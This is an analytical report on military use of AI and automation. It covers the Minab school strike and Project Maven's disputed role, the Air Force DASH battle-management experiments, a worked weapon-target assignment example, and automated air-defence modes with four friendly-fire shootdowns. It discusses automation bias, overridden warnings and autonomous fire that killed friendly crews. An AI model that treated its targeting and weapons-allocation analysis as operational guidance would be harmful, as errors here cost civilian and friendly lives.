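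According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an American analyst flagged the changes in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but nobody had linked that tool to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. A US official similarly told the news agency AP that an analyst identified the school as early as seven years ago and that the people developing targets never learned of it.

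The target records were in two databases. The older one, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Its intended replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Both displayed warnings that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. Cohen's sources say that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike.

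*知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a Xinhua summary of CNN's reporting, adds that Pentagon leaders kept pressing lower-ranking officers for targets before the war and for weeks after it began. Analysts therefore updated the most threatening targets first, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Harici, drawing on the same reporting, says that fixed facilities had a lower priority, so nobody updated the entry for the base beside the school. This order made sense for finding targets, but a building can change its use without moving, and nobody had confirmed that this one was still military. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old. In a more recent image, from December 2025, people appear to be playing in the schoolyard.

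People had further chances to catch the error. Former military officials told Albergotti that reviewers normally look over planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can request a detailed software comparison of old and new images. Nobody has established whether reviewers requested one for Minab, or whether Central Command ordered the optional vetting. Albergotti's sources point out that a reviewer who did not compare new photographs with old ones had little reason to doubt the record. Someone familiar with the strike told The Washington Post (2026) that there was at first "some confusion on why it was on the target list". Two Israeli officials told the newspaper that nobody had cross-checked the target with Israel's military.

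Michigan Public (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by 90 per cent before the Minab strike. These teams work with commanders on target planning and help to make sure that targets are military. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief in the office that led this work, told AP that the cuts stopped the office from updating no-strike lists that staff already knew were out of date. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarises a later Bloomberg investigation, which found that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site before the attack.

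According to AP's reconstruction of the last hour before the strike, bombs fell on Tehran at about 9:40, and when the news reached the school, staff telephoned parents to collect their children. State media announced at 10:15 that schools across the country were closing. One father collected his son and headed to the supermarket, and ten minutes later he heard the explosions. Cruise missiles fly to coordinates planners have loaded, so there was no pilot overhead who might have noticed families at the gate.

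Counts of the dead vary. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, lists at least 157 killed and 95 wounded. AP reports that the group identified all 157 by name, including 123 children, and gives an upper estimate of 168. The UN mission also counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Iranian state media gave the number 168. AP treats this as the total, while Cohen treats it as the number of children and adds 14 adults, for a total of 182. That is close to the "about 180" in Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). The best-supported minimum is 157, because Airwars' researchers compared dozens of sources and reconstructed family trees to link the victims.

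### An inquiry that nobody outside can read

The Pentagon had not published its investigation by 23 October 2026, EconoTimes reports. An officer from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted findings in April. In May Cooper told Congress that the work was "coming to an end". Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to withhold the results until after the November elections.

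The third stage of damage assessment had not begun by early July either. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official replied that the Pentagon meant the independent inquiry to replace that stage, and that the two could not run at the same time. Cohen's sources also say that only a handful of officers at Central Command could read what the inquiry had learned, while other commanders were still launching strikes and could have used it to avoid similar mistakes.

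The legal questions also remain open. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, and the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

### Whether Maven or people were to blame

Albergotti's sources blame analysts, who they say missed changes in the satellite images and either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

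Bloomberg's sources, who took part in the internal review, give Maven a larger role. According to EconoTimes' summary, they say the system took in the old classification and recommended the site as a target for the first day of the war. They also say some staff at Central Command trusted its recommendations too much, which would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without adequate checking. Maven had cut the work of compiling target lists from hours to minutes. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that a person made the final decision, though this was his opinion and not a finding of the inquiry.

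These accounts are mostly compatible. Maven used a record that people had left uncorrected, and people approved the result. None of the accounts has Maven misreading a picture of the school. How much the recommendation added is still in dispute. A July letter to Hegseth from Senator Kaine's office (2026) refers to "preselected lists of targets", and if the school was already on one, commanders might have attacked it without Maven. But a site on a newly generated list can look newly checked. An investigator would need the system's logs to see whether the warning about old data appeared beside the recommendation, and how long anyone looked at it.

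Time pressure explains both mistakes better than automation bias alone, since accepting a recommendation and ignoring a warning each let officers work through the target list faster. Officers who simply trusted their computers would have obeyed the warnings in the databases, but the commanders in CNN's account overrode them.

### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. The command has also added more public information and tightened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

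Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases, a weakness that remains from 2019, so a correction may again be recorded in one tool while another uses the old record. Extra flags will not help much if commanders can dismiss them as easily as they did in February. A stricter design would keep any building off the strike list until a named officer had confirmed its present use from a recent image and a public map. A commander could still override the block in an emergency, but would have to sign for it.

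### Whether such software improves targeting

The best argument for AI in targeting is that software might have prevented the human failure at Minab. Albergotti notes that Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that automatically comparing the target list with services such as Google Maps could pick out suspicious entries for a person to examine. A program could repeat that comparison every night for every fixed target on the list, which ten reviewers could not do.

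The argument is convincing for this job because the software only raises doubts, and an analyst can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes. When software proposes targets, a false alarm may put a harmless building on the list, so success at raising doubts is no evidence that software can propose targets well. Software also can't replace the people who have to follow up its warnings. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for failing to verify intelligence. But he also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 it was hard to find anyone to fill the posts.

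Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars and says the cars have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, despite some horrific crashes. The comparison depends on accident rates, and calculating an equivalent rate for air strikes would require a count of the strikes that used AI, which the US military keeps secret.

*Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) study for Airwars, compares civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven's introduction there in December 2017. Engineers had trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country before the models arrived at Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were stationed. Shabibi found that civilian harm increased after Maven's introduction and found no evidence that the software had reduced it.

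The study counts against any claim that early Maven made strikes visibly safer, but it cannot show that Maven caused the increase. Shabibi acknowledges that the number of strikes that used the algorithms remains classified, so the figures for the period after December 2017 mix strikes with and without them. President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, and declared American strikes there rose from about 35 that year to more than 60 in 2019. Even if each strike had remained equally dangerous to civilians, that growth alone would have raised casualties by more than 70 per cent. Targeting was not reliably safe before Maven either, since an American strike in September 2016 killed up to 22 members of friendly forces.

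A fair test would compare harm per strike with and without the software, for similar targets under the same rules. If one strike in ten harmed civilians and the software halved that rate, researchers would need about 430 strikes in each group, several times the yearly total in Somalia, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual level of statistical significance.

A force could learn something sooner, and without attacking anyone, by giving two teams the same old target list. If 20 of the 1,000 sites on it had since become schools, clinics or homes, the organisers could count how many of those 20 each team caught with and without Maven, when allowed 7.2 minutes per target and when allowed an hour. The more than 13,000 targets struck in Iran would provide enough evidence from real attacks, provided that the Pentagon recorded which ones Maven had recommended and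 investigated civilian harm equally carefully in all of them.

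## Making plans and matching weapons to targets

A commander who has approved a list of targets still needs a plan for dealing with them. In the earlier example, aircraft could bomb the missile-boat base tonight, or ships could blockade it for a month. Either plan would take forces away from other tasks.

### From intent to assignments

Planning starts from the commander's intent, a short statement of what the operation should achieve and what the situation should be when it ends. Suppose the intent is to keep tankers moving through the strait for two weeks without hitting the port town beside the base. The staff turns this into tasks, such as finding the boats, protecting the tankers and saving enough missiles for the second week. It then works out several courses of action. One is to attack the boats in harbour, which could be quick but puts the town at risk. Another is to escort the tankers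 and shoot only at boats that approach, which spares the town but ties up warships and lets the enemy choose when to attack. The staff turns the chosen plan into assignments, each matching an aircraft and weapon to a boat and a time.

"Course of action" can mean plans of very different sizes. A theatre staff's plan may run for weeks, while what the US Air Force calls a "battle course of action" covers a single task and the support it needs. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team working on battle management, gives the example of a bomber that could reach its target from several directions (Henley, 2026, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*). Each route has its own risks and needs different support from tankers, jammers or reconnaissance aircraft. Most published test results for planning software concern these smaller plans.

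### The Transformational Model

Ohlund's team began developing the Transformational Model in 2022. It divides command and control into 52 decisions, or subfunctions, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. Thirteen of them belong to battle management, the direction of forces during an operation. The U.S. Air Force's *Request for Information (RFI) Transformational Model* (2023) describes the model as a set of functional definitions, though some press reports call it an AI. Each definition specifies a choice, which either a person or a program can make, and the information it requires.

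The team wanted a standard for judging headquarters. DefenseScoop's *Air Force develops new model for battle management* reports that analysts who watched existing staffs at work could describe the process but couldn't tell whether it was any good.

The Air Force has concentrated its experiments on three of the 13 functions. An "effector" is anything that produces an effect on a target, such as a bomber, a ship's missile or a jammer.

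| Function | What it produces | What a person has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive actionable entity | Objects worth acting on, and possible actions | What may count as a target |
| Match effectors | A ranked list of units and weapons for each action | Which targets matter most, and what to hold in reserve |
| Generate battle courses of action | Routes, timings and supporting actions, with their costs and risks | How much cost and risk to accept |

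The second and third functions suit software best, because much of the work is checking ranges, fuel, timings and availability. It is harder to say whether the first does, because two sources describe it differently. DefenseScoop describes it as determining whether an object should become a target. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, describes it as recommending what to do about a target, which implies that somebody has already chosen it. Under DefenseScoop's wording, the software would do part of target approval, so buyers should settle which description applies to a tool.

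The Air Force wants its tool for matching effectors to targets to produce a "partially ordered set" of matches as its main output, according to the tender text on BidNet Direct, a site that lists government contracts. In such a set, some options clearly beat others, but some pairs are left unranked. If one missile is more likely to hit and another is cheaper, neither is better until someone decides how much a higher chance of hitting is worth. Leaving such pairs unranked is a useful safeguard, because giving every option a single score settles that question in advance. Knogin's *Effector Matching Engine*, a vendor's product description, lists scoring factors such as range and suitability for the target, each with an adjustable weight, so whoever sets the weights makes part of the commander's decision.

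### The weapon-target assignment problem

Operations researchers call the core of this task the weapon-target assignment problem. A force has several weapons, each with some chance of stopping each threat, and each threat endangers something of a certain value. The force must decide which weapon to fire at which threat to minimize the expected loss.

For a defence against missiles, let Vⱼ be the value of what missile j threatens and pᵢⱼ the probability that interceptor i stops it. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if interceptor i is to engage missile j, and 0 if not. The computer looks for the assignment that minimises

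L = Σⱼ Vⱼ Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼxᵢⱼ), with Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every interceptor i.

The product is the chance that missile j gets past everything fired at it, assuming that the interceptors fail independently and that a missile nobody engages always hits. The condition on the right limits each interceptor to one missile.

In one example, one missile is heading for asset A, worth 10, and another for asset B, worth 6. Interceptor 1 stops the missile heading for A with probability 0.8 and the one heading for B with probability 0.7. For interceptor 2, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.1. If both interceptors fire, there are four possible plans.

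| Plan | Expected value saved, B worth 6 | Expected value saved, B worth 2 | Chance A survives | Chance B survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 defends A, 2 defends B | 8.6 | 8.2 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 defends B, 2 defends A | **11.2** | 8.4 | 70% | 70% |
| Both defend A | 9.4 | **9.4** | 94% | 0% |
| Both defend B | 4.4 | 1.5 | 0% | 73% |

The best plan sends interceptor 1 to B and interceptor 2 to A, and saves 0.7 × 6 + 0.7 × 10 = 11.2. A crew that took the best shot first would save only 9.4. They would use interceptor 1 to defend A, saving 8, and then send interceptor 2 to A as well, because it would add more there than at B. Interceptor 1 is the better weapon against both missiles, but it is needed at B because interceptor 2 is nearly useless there.

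Now suppose someone sets B's value at 2 and everything else stays the same. The best plan sends both interceptors to A and leaves B undefended. The plan changes when B's value falls below about 3.4, so whoever enters B's value decides whether B is defended, perhaps weeks before the attack and without realizing it.

Limits also change the answer. If the commander requires at least an even chance of saving B, the computer has to send interceptor 1 there even with B worth 2, and the expected value saved drops from 9.4 to 8.4. The total also leaves out risk. With B worth 6, the best plan has a 30 per cent chance of losing A, while sending both interceptors to A cuts that to 6 per cent. If A is the only airfield within reach, a commander could reasonably choose the plan with the lower total. The formula doesn't account for the next attack either. Keeping interceptor 2 in reserve would lower the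 expected saving by 3.2, from 11.2 to 8, and whether the reserve is worth that depends on a judgement about what the enemy will do next.

The argument for using a computer is that there are too many possible plans for a person to compare. Ten interceptors and ten missiles allow 10 billion plans in which every interceptor fires, and twenty of each allow about 10²⁶. Software can find a very good plan before an officer finishes reading the display. But its choice also depends on the probabilities it is given. If jamming has halved interceptor 2's chance of saving A to 0.35 and the computer still uses the old figure, it will choose the plan it valued at 11.2. That plan would now save only 7.7, while sending both interceptors to A would save 8.7.

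### What the DASH experiments tested

The Air Force tested software for these functions in 2025 in a series of wargames called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Each wargame lasted two weeks and took place in an unclassified office in Las Vegas. Programmers from companies and the Air Force built tools for one function at a time, sitting beside battle managers, the officers and enlisted staff who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight.

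DASH 1, held in April, set the format for later experiments. A mixed American and Canadian staff worked through a combat scenario in the usual way, then through a similar one with the new tools. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment* reports that with the tools, the staff dealt with twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions. Some of the gain may have come from practice on the first scenario.

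DASH 2, in July, tested software that matches effectors to tasks. Six companies and one military team took part, and DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) describes the 45-minute practice runs. When an order arrived, the software listed the weapons available in the area, ranked them and often gave reasons. The lists included Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers and satellites. One sergeant said that for a reconnaissance task he would automatically think of an aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. Showing people options they would otherwise overlook may be the clearest benefit in the series.

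DASH 3, in September, moved on to planning courses of action in battle. It involved seven teams and American, Canadian and British operators. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*.

| | DASH 1 | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
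| Function | Perceive actionable entity | Match effectors | Generate battle courses of action |
| Speed with software | Seven times faster | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | Plans in under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people |
| Quantity | Three times as many valid solutions | 30 times as many options | Several plans for each problem |
| Quality | Errors on par with people's | Errors on par with people's | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for people |

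The headline figures omit two of the measures planned in the tender for DASH 3, also on BidNet Direct: how many opportunities for a decision the human-machine team missed and how confident the operator was in the result.

### How much the results prove

The speed figures depend heavily on what one counts. Ohlund said that the DASH 2 software made recommendations 16 times faster than people. Major General Robert Claude, another member of the team, said that people took about 16 minutes to produce three plans and that the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that this is 400 times faster per plan. For DASH 3, Ohlund described the software as "up to 90% faster", but cutting 19 minutes to less than one is a reduction of about 95 per cent. Some of these figures may include the time an operator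 needs to read the plans and choose one. Commanders care about that total time, and including it would explain why the gain is sometimes so much smaller.

A large number of options isn't always a help either. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, as the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports. That is 300 for each problem, and an operator has three minutes per problem. At 30 seconds each, the operator can check six. One company's recommendations were about 70 per cent valid, so if its ranking did nothing to push flawed options down the list, about two of those six would be bad. (The Air Force adds that one fix to the algorithm would have raised the figure above 90 per cent, which is an estimate of what would have happened and not a test result.)

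The 97 per cent in DASH 3 is the score of the best competing tool, and the Air Force has not published the others' scores. The highest of several scores tends to overstate how reliable the tool is. If seven tools were all 80 per cent reliable and each produced 30 plans, the highest score would be close to 90 per cent by chance. Luck of that size can't explain the gap between 97 and 48, so at least one tool almost certainly beat the people taking part on this measure. But the figure doesn't show how well a typical tool would perform.

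The human operators also worked under difficult conditions. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately taken them "outside of their comfort zone" and put them under time pressure. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators had to absorb about 20 pages of briefing, including tables of how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat a given target, and they forgot or misremembered some of it. The winning company had cleaned up all of that data for its software beforehand. A fairer comparison would give experienced staff officers a familiar problem and a well-organised reference sheet. The 48 per cent figure still matters, because in a real war tired and junior people would also face problems they had not trained for.

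Breaking Defense reports only that the Air Force evaluated the plans, and Henley doesn't identify the judges or say whether they knew which plans came from software. Blind grading matters more here because the Air Force team that ran the experiment wants this approach to succeed. "Viable and tactically valid" is also a modest standard, since a workable plan can still be worse than another, or predictable to an enemy who has the same software. Playing the plans out against a thinking opponent would be a better test. AI may make this easier. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports a senior Air Force official's prediction that AI will transform wargames.

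The errors in DASH 2 show why the judges matter. Claude said that some of the software's plans were not completely viable and that the mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather. An officer would easily spot the error in a plan to attack an aircraft with a tank, but to see that an infrared-guided bomb doesn't suit the weather, the officer has to know the weapon and remember the forecast. Claude blamed the two-week deadline and expected later versions to do better.

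DASH 3 could not show whether the tools had overcome the best-known errors of the previous test, which involved weather. Its simulation did not fully include weather, so the organisers announced closed airfields and delays by hand. The best tool got 97 per cent of its plans right, but in a test that mostly left weather out.

Ohlund also said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of the model's 13 steps. Errors can build up from step to step. If each step were right 97 per cent of the time, and errors were independent and nobody caught them, three steps in a row would all be right 91 per cent of the time, and all 13 would be right only 67 per cent of the time.

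In May 2026 the Air Force joined three functions using tools from different companies. A captain said that a task which had taken a team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier now took about a fifth of that time. The software may not account for all of the improvement, because the team had also had a week's practice. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that the analysis was still going on. The DASH of July 2026 was more realistic in that the rules of engagement changed during the runs and some problems had no perfect answer. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no performance figures for it.

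### Language models and larger plans

Language models can read an order and draft a plan in ordinary prose, so they could help with the larger plans that a theatre staff writes, but the evidence for this is thinner. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* advertises a 36 per cent cut in planning time from Thunderforge, a Pentagon project at the American commands for the Pacific and Europe. This is a sales claim, since the company sells such tools. The figure is plausible because it leaves most of the planning time in place, and much of a large staff's time goes on meetings, approvals and waiting for information, which faster drafting does little to shorten.

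In a small experiment at the US Air Force Academy, participants worked alone or in pairs, with or without ChatGPT 4.0, on problems such as designing a way to communicate silently. Experts found the ideas from people who had used the AI more original but harder to put into practice, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Fight's On!* (2025). The laboratory recommends using AI early, to widen the range of ideas, and people afterwards, to narrow it. The findings are preliminary, participants were inventing equipment rather than planning an operation, and newer models may produce much more practical ideas. But the advice fits DASH 2, where the software suggested weapons the operators would not have considered and people had to catch the suggestions that would not work.

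The same publication warns that designers often automate as much as they can and leave people with whatever the machine cannot do, so an operator who has barely been following events suddenly has to fix a problem. A staff that only approves finished plans could end up in that position. Having staff members write one plan by hand for every few the software writes would take time but keep them in practice.

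Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, examines an experimental planner called COA-GPT and worries about what such systems measure. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, recalls that Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary for much of the Vietnam War, relied on counts of enemy dead, which were easy to collect but a poor measure of who was winning. A planner that maximises targets destroyed could repeat the mistake much faster, and all its plans could still pass as viable.

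### What stays with the commander

Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the Transformational Model, wants machines to take over routine decisions so that people can concentrate on those that "require moral judgement" (quoted in Brown, *Air Force plans to add 'science' to the 'art' of war*). These two kinds of decision are harder to separate than this suggests. Assigning two interceptors is a routine calculation, but the value of B may represent the lives of a ship's crew. CSBA's scheme of human command and machine control has the same difficulty.

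The commander has to set the aim, put values on what the force is protecting, and decide how much risk is acceptable, including the risk to civilians and the risk of running out of missiles. Few commanders can say offhand whether a fuel depot is worth 6 or 2, but software can help by showing the value at which its recommendation would change. If it shows that site B goes undefended when valued below 3.4, an officer can consider whether B is worth more than that. An officer who sees only a recommendation to send both interceptors to site A is more likely to approve it without much thought.

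The remaining decision is whether to act at all. Ohlund points out that an air battle manager is not authorized to order a cyber attack or an action in space, and only prepares the options for a commander who is. A tool built to generate strike options will produce 300 of them, but it will include waiting, warning the other side or leaving the target alone only if somebody has told it to include them and to work out their drawbacks as carefully as those of the strikes.

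## Air and missile defence: when a computer may fire

The captain of a ship under missile attack usually can't delay a decision, as a theatre commander often can. In air and missile defence, armed forces have let computers fire weapons by themselves for more than forty years.

### Why this task came first

In October 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-made Styx missiles, killing 47 of its crew. The attack persuaded navies that sailors aiming guns by hand could not reliably stop a missile, and the US Navy expected Soviet bombers and submarines to fire dozens at once. By the mid-1980s it had put two automated defences on its ships. The Phalanx gun is a last resort at close range, and the Aegis combat system links a ship's radar, computers and missile launchers. The US Army fielded its Patriot missile system in the same decade.

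Short warning was the main reason for letting a computer fire. By the earlier figures, a crew may have 55 seconds to decide about one sea-skimming missile and 7 seconds about a faster one. The task also suits a computer because the target is easy to describe over open sea, and a missile has nobody on board.

### Operating modes

Phalanx carries its own radars and a six-barrelled gun on one mount. Its computer checks whether an object is coming closer, whether it could still turn to hit the ship, and whether its speed lies between limits that the crew can change. In automatic mode the gun then opens fire, tracks its bullets on radar and corrects its aim. In manual mode the computer makes the same checks and recommends a shot, and an operator presses the button to fire. Phalanx sends no identification query, so it may fire at a friendly object that meets these criteria. In the 1991 Gulf War,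 a Phalanx in automatic mode on the frigate USS *Jarrett* fired at a cloud of decoy foil released by the battleship USS *Missouri*, and four rounds hit the battleship.

Patriot's computer classifies each object it tracks, mainly by how the object flies and whether it answers the identification query, and ranks the threats. In semi-automatic mode, an operator orders each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires at objects that qualify as targets unless an operator intervenes. A crew can use automatic mode for ballistic missiles and semi-automatic mode for aircraft, but this protects an aircraft only if the computer has classified it as an aircraft.

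Public descriptions of Aegis's operating modes differ. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons, describes settings from manual through semi-automatic to "Auto-Special", in which the ship fires by itself at any track that meets conditions the crew has entered. Peter Singer's *Wired for War* (2009) also lists a "casualty" mode, in which the system does whatever it calculates will save the ship. The two books may describe different versions of the software.

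| System | A person orders each shot | The system fires by itself | What the crew can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Manual | Automatic | Order the gun to hold fire |
| Patriot | Semi-automatic | Automatic | Stop an engagement, or take launchers off "ready" |
| Aegis | Manual or semi-automatic | Auto-Special | Stop an engagement, or turn a key that blocks all launches |

### What the crew decides beforehand

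The Navy calls the conditions for automatic fire "doctrine statements". A crew might set the ship to fire two missiles at any object that flies faster than 200 metres a second and lower than 100 metres, approaches from the north-east, comes within 30 kilometres and has not answered the identification query. If an object does not meet all of these conditions, a person decides whether to fire. The crew can keep several statements active at once, so that the ship fires automatically at one kind of threat but needs approval to fire at another.

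Changing any of these numbers reduces one kind of error but increases another. Raising the speed limit to 400 metres a second would protect almost every friendly jet, but firing at an ordinary cruise missile would then need approval too. The choice of weapon also matters. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) reports that American warships in the Red Sea shot down Houthi drones with interceptors that cost a hundred times more than the drones. A statement that assigned two missiles to every drone would empty a destroyer's 90 or so launch cells after 45 drones.

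Higher commanders also limit when crews may fire, by setting what American forces call the weapons control status. Under "weapons tight", crews may fire only at objects they have positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly, which puts a friendly pilot with a broken transponder in great danger.

### Command by negation, and what a veto takes

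Under command by negation, a subordinate or a system goes ahead unless a superior objects. An American admiral normally gives one officer, often a cruiser's captain, authority over the air defence of a group of ships. That officer can fire without asking, while the admiral's staff listen and overrule when necessary. In much the same way, a ship in Auto-Special can fire without asking its own captain, who can overrule it.

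A superior can veto a shot after launch only if the order reaches the crew in time. If a ship fires at an object 20 kilometres away and its interceptor averages 1,000 metres a second, the superior has about 20 seconds to notice, decide and get an order through. The wording of the order also matters. In American air defence, a crew given the order "cease fire" stops shooting but lets missiles already in flight continue to the target. "Hold fire", the emergency order, requires the crew to stop those missiles too if they can. For some missiles, the crew can do this by switching off the radar beam that the missile homes on.

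The superior also needs information that the shooter lacks or has missed. Attention is harder to guarantee. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, recalls a general asking how to keep a crew vigilant through 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom before one minute of panic. (Experiments on how well people monitor automation belong to the section on testing human control.)

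### Four shootdowns and their causes

Investigators have published unusually detailed findings on four incidents in which American air defences shot down friendly or civilian aircraft. In each case, several things had gone wrong before the defences fired.

| Case | Sensors | Software and displays | Crew | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner, 1988 | Ship's radar tracked it correctly | Main screens did not show whether it was climbing | Reported a descent that was not happening | Ship had no equipment to follow civil air traffic control |
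| British Tornado, 2003 | Aircraft's transponder was not working | Definition of an enemy missile was too broad | Trusted the label and fired | Battery lacked its own communications equipment |
| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | Patriot radars contributed to a false track | System treated the track as a ballistic missile | Made launchers ready while the system was on automatic | Units had little shared picture to check against |
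| US Navy F/A-18, 2024 | Radar coverage was reduced, identification equipment faulty | Identification replies did not match shared tracks | Missed or ignored calls to stop | Cruiser had trained and planned too little with its group |

#### USS *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The cruiser shot it down about seven minutes later, killing all 290 people on board.

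The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, examined the ship's data tapes, which showed an aircraft climbing steadily through about 12,000 feet at roughly 380 knots and transmitting a civilian code. Yet people in the ship's combat centre reported that it was descending and speeding up. One operator also reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had probably picked up the code from another aircraft on the ground, because he had left his equipment pointed at the airfield while the airliner flew away.

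Fogarty attributed the misreading to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", in which people fit new evidence to what they already expect. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat. Seven of the cruiser's ten radio warnings went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive.

The inquiry concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. This is a little generous to the design, because the displays made correct data easy to misread. To see whether the aircraft was climbing, an operator had to compare successive altitude figures on a small screen while the ship was manoeuvring hard and firing its guns. Later analysts have also suggested that the network gave the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a different aircraft, so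 some of the crew may have looked up the wrong aircraft.

#### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that the computer had labelled the aircraft an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes on radars. The criteria for this label covered missiles from all over the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The battery could contact other units only through another battery because its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

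The crew had about a minute, believed they were under attack, and fired. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry judged that if they had waited, the computer would probably have changed the Tornado's label as the aircraft's path changed.

Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq. According to Scharre, a false ballistic missile track appeared, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them in case they were needed. The system was on automatic, so it launched at once.

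The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and published a summary in 2005. It judged eight of the nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles successful and the ninth probably successful. It also found that the identification query had performed poorly, that batteries had too little contact with the rest of the air defence network, and that Patriot's procedures and displays suited a heavy missile attack that did not happen. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile engaged. With some 60 batteries watching, even a very rare error was likely to occur across so many flights. The Board recommended giving operators more control.

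In *Patriot Wars* (CNAS, 2017), Hawley doubts that more human control is enough. He writes that tests had revealed the classification errors long before the war, but the Army had neither corrected them nor prepared crews for them. Automation had turned the operators into supervisors, but their training still consisted largely of routine drills. The ability to overrule the computer is of little use to operators who have only practised agreeing with it. Hawley's argument fits the Tornado case, in which people made the final decision. It fits the F/A-18 case less well, because semi-automatic mode would at least have required somebody to order the launch.

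#### USS *Gettysburg*, 2024

Because of the faulty identification equipment and intermittent data link described earlier, the cruiser had two returning Super Hornets marked "unknown". The Navy's investigation also shows that a veto can be slow to arrive.

*Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the *Harry S. Truman* carrier group. It had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, TWZ reports, and its crew had not helped plan that day's strikes on Yemen. A Houthi counterattack came sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence. The captain was surprised enough to call his superiors about it. Investigators found that some crew members did not follow procedures that should have prevented the shots, and that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

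According to Air Force Times, the carrier group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown a missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain could have ordered the cruiser to stop based on this information, but did not do so for almost five minutes. The cruiser had fired both missiles within about a minute. It also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire on it.

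According to the published findings, the cause was the captain's decision, made with a poor understanding of the situation, and not an automatic launch. A strict written rule might have protected the jets. A fighter about to land on a carrier normally flies well below 150 metres a second, so the example statement above, with its minimum speed of 200, would not have applied to it. The public accounts don't give the jets' actual speeds. The Navy has since started 15 training initiatives.

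#### Kuwait, 2026

Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es on the night of 1 March 2026, US time, during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones, and all six crew members ejected safely (CENTCOM, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026).

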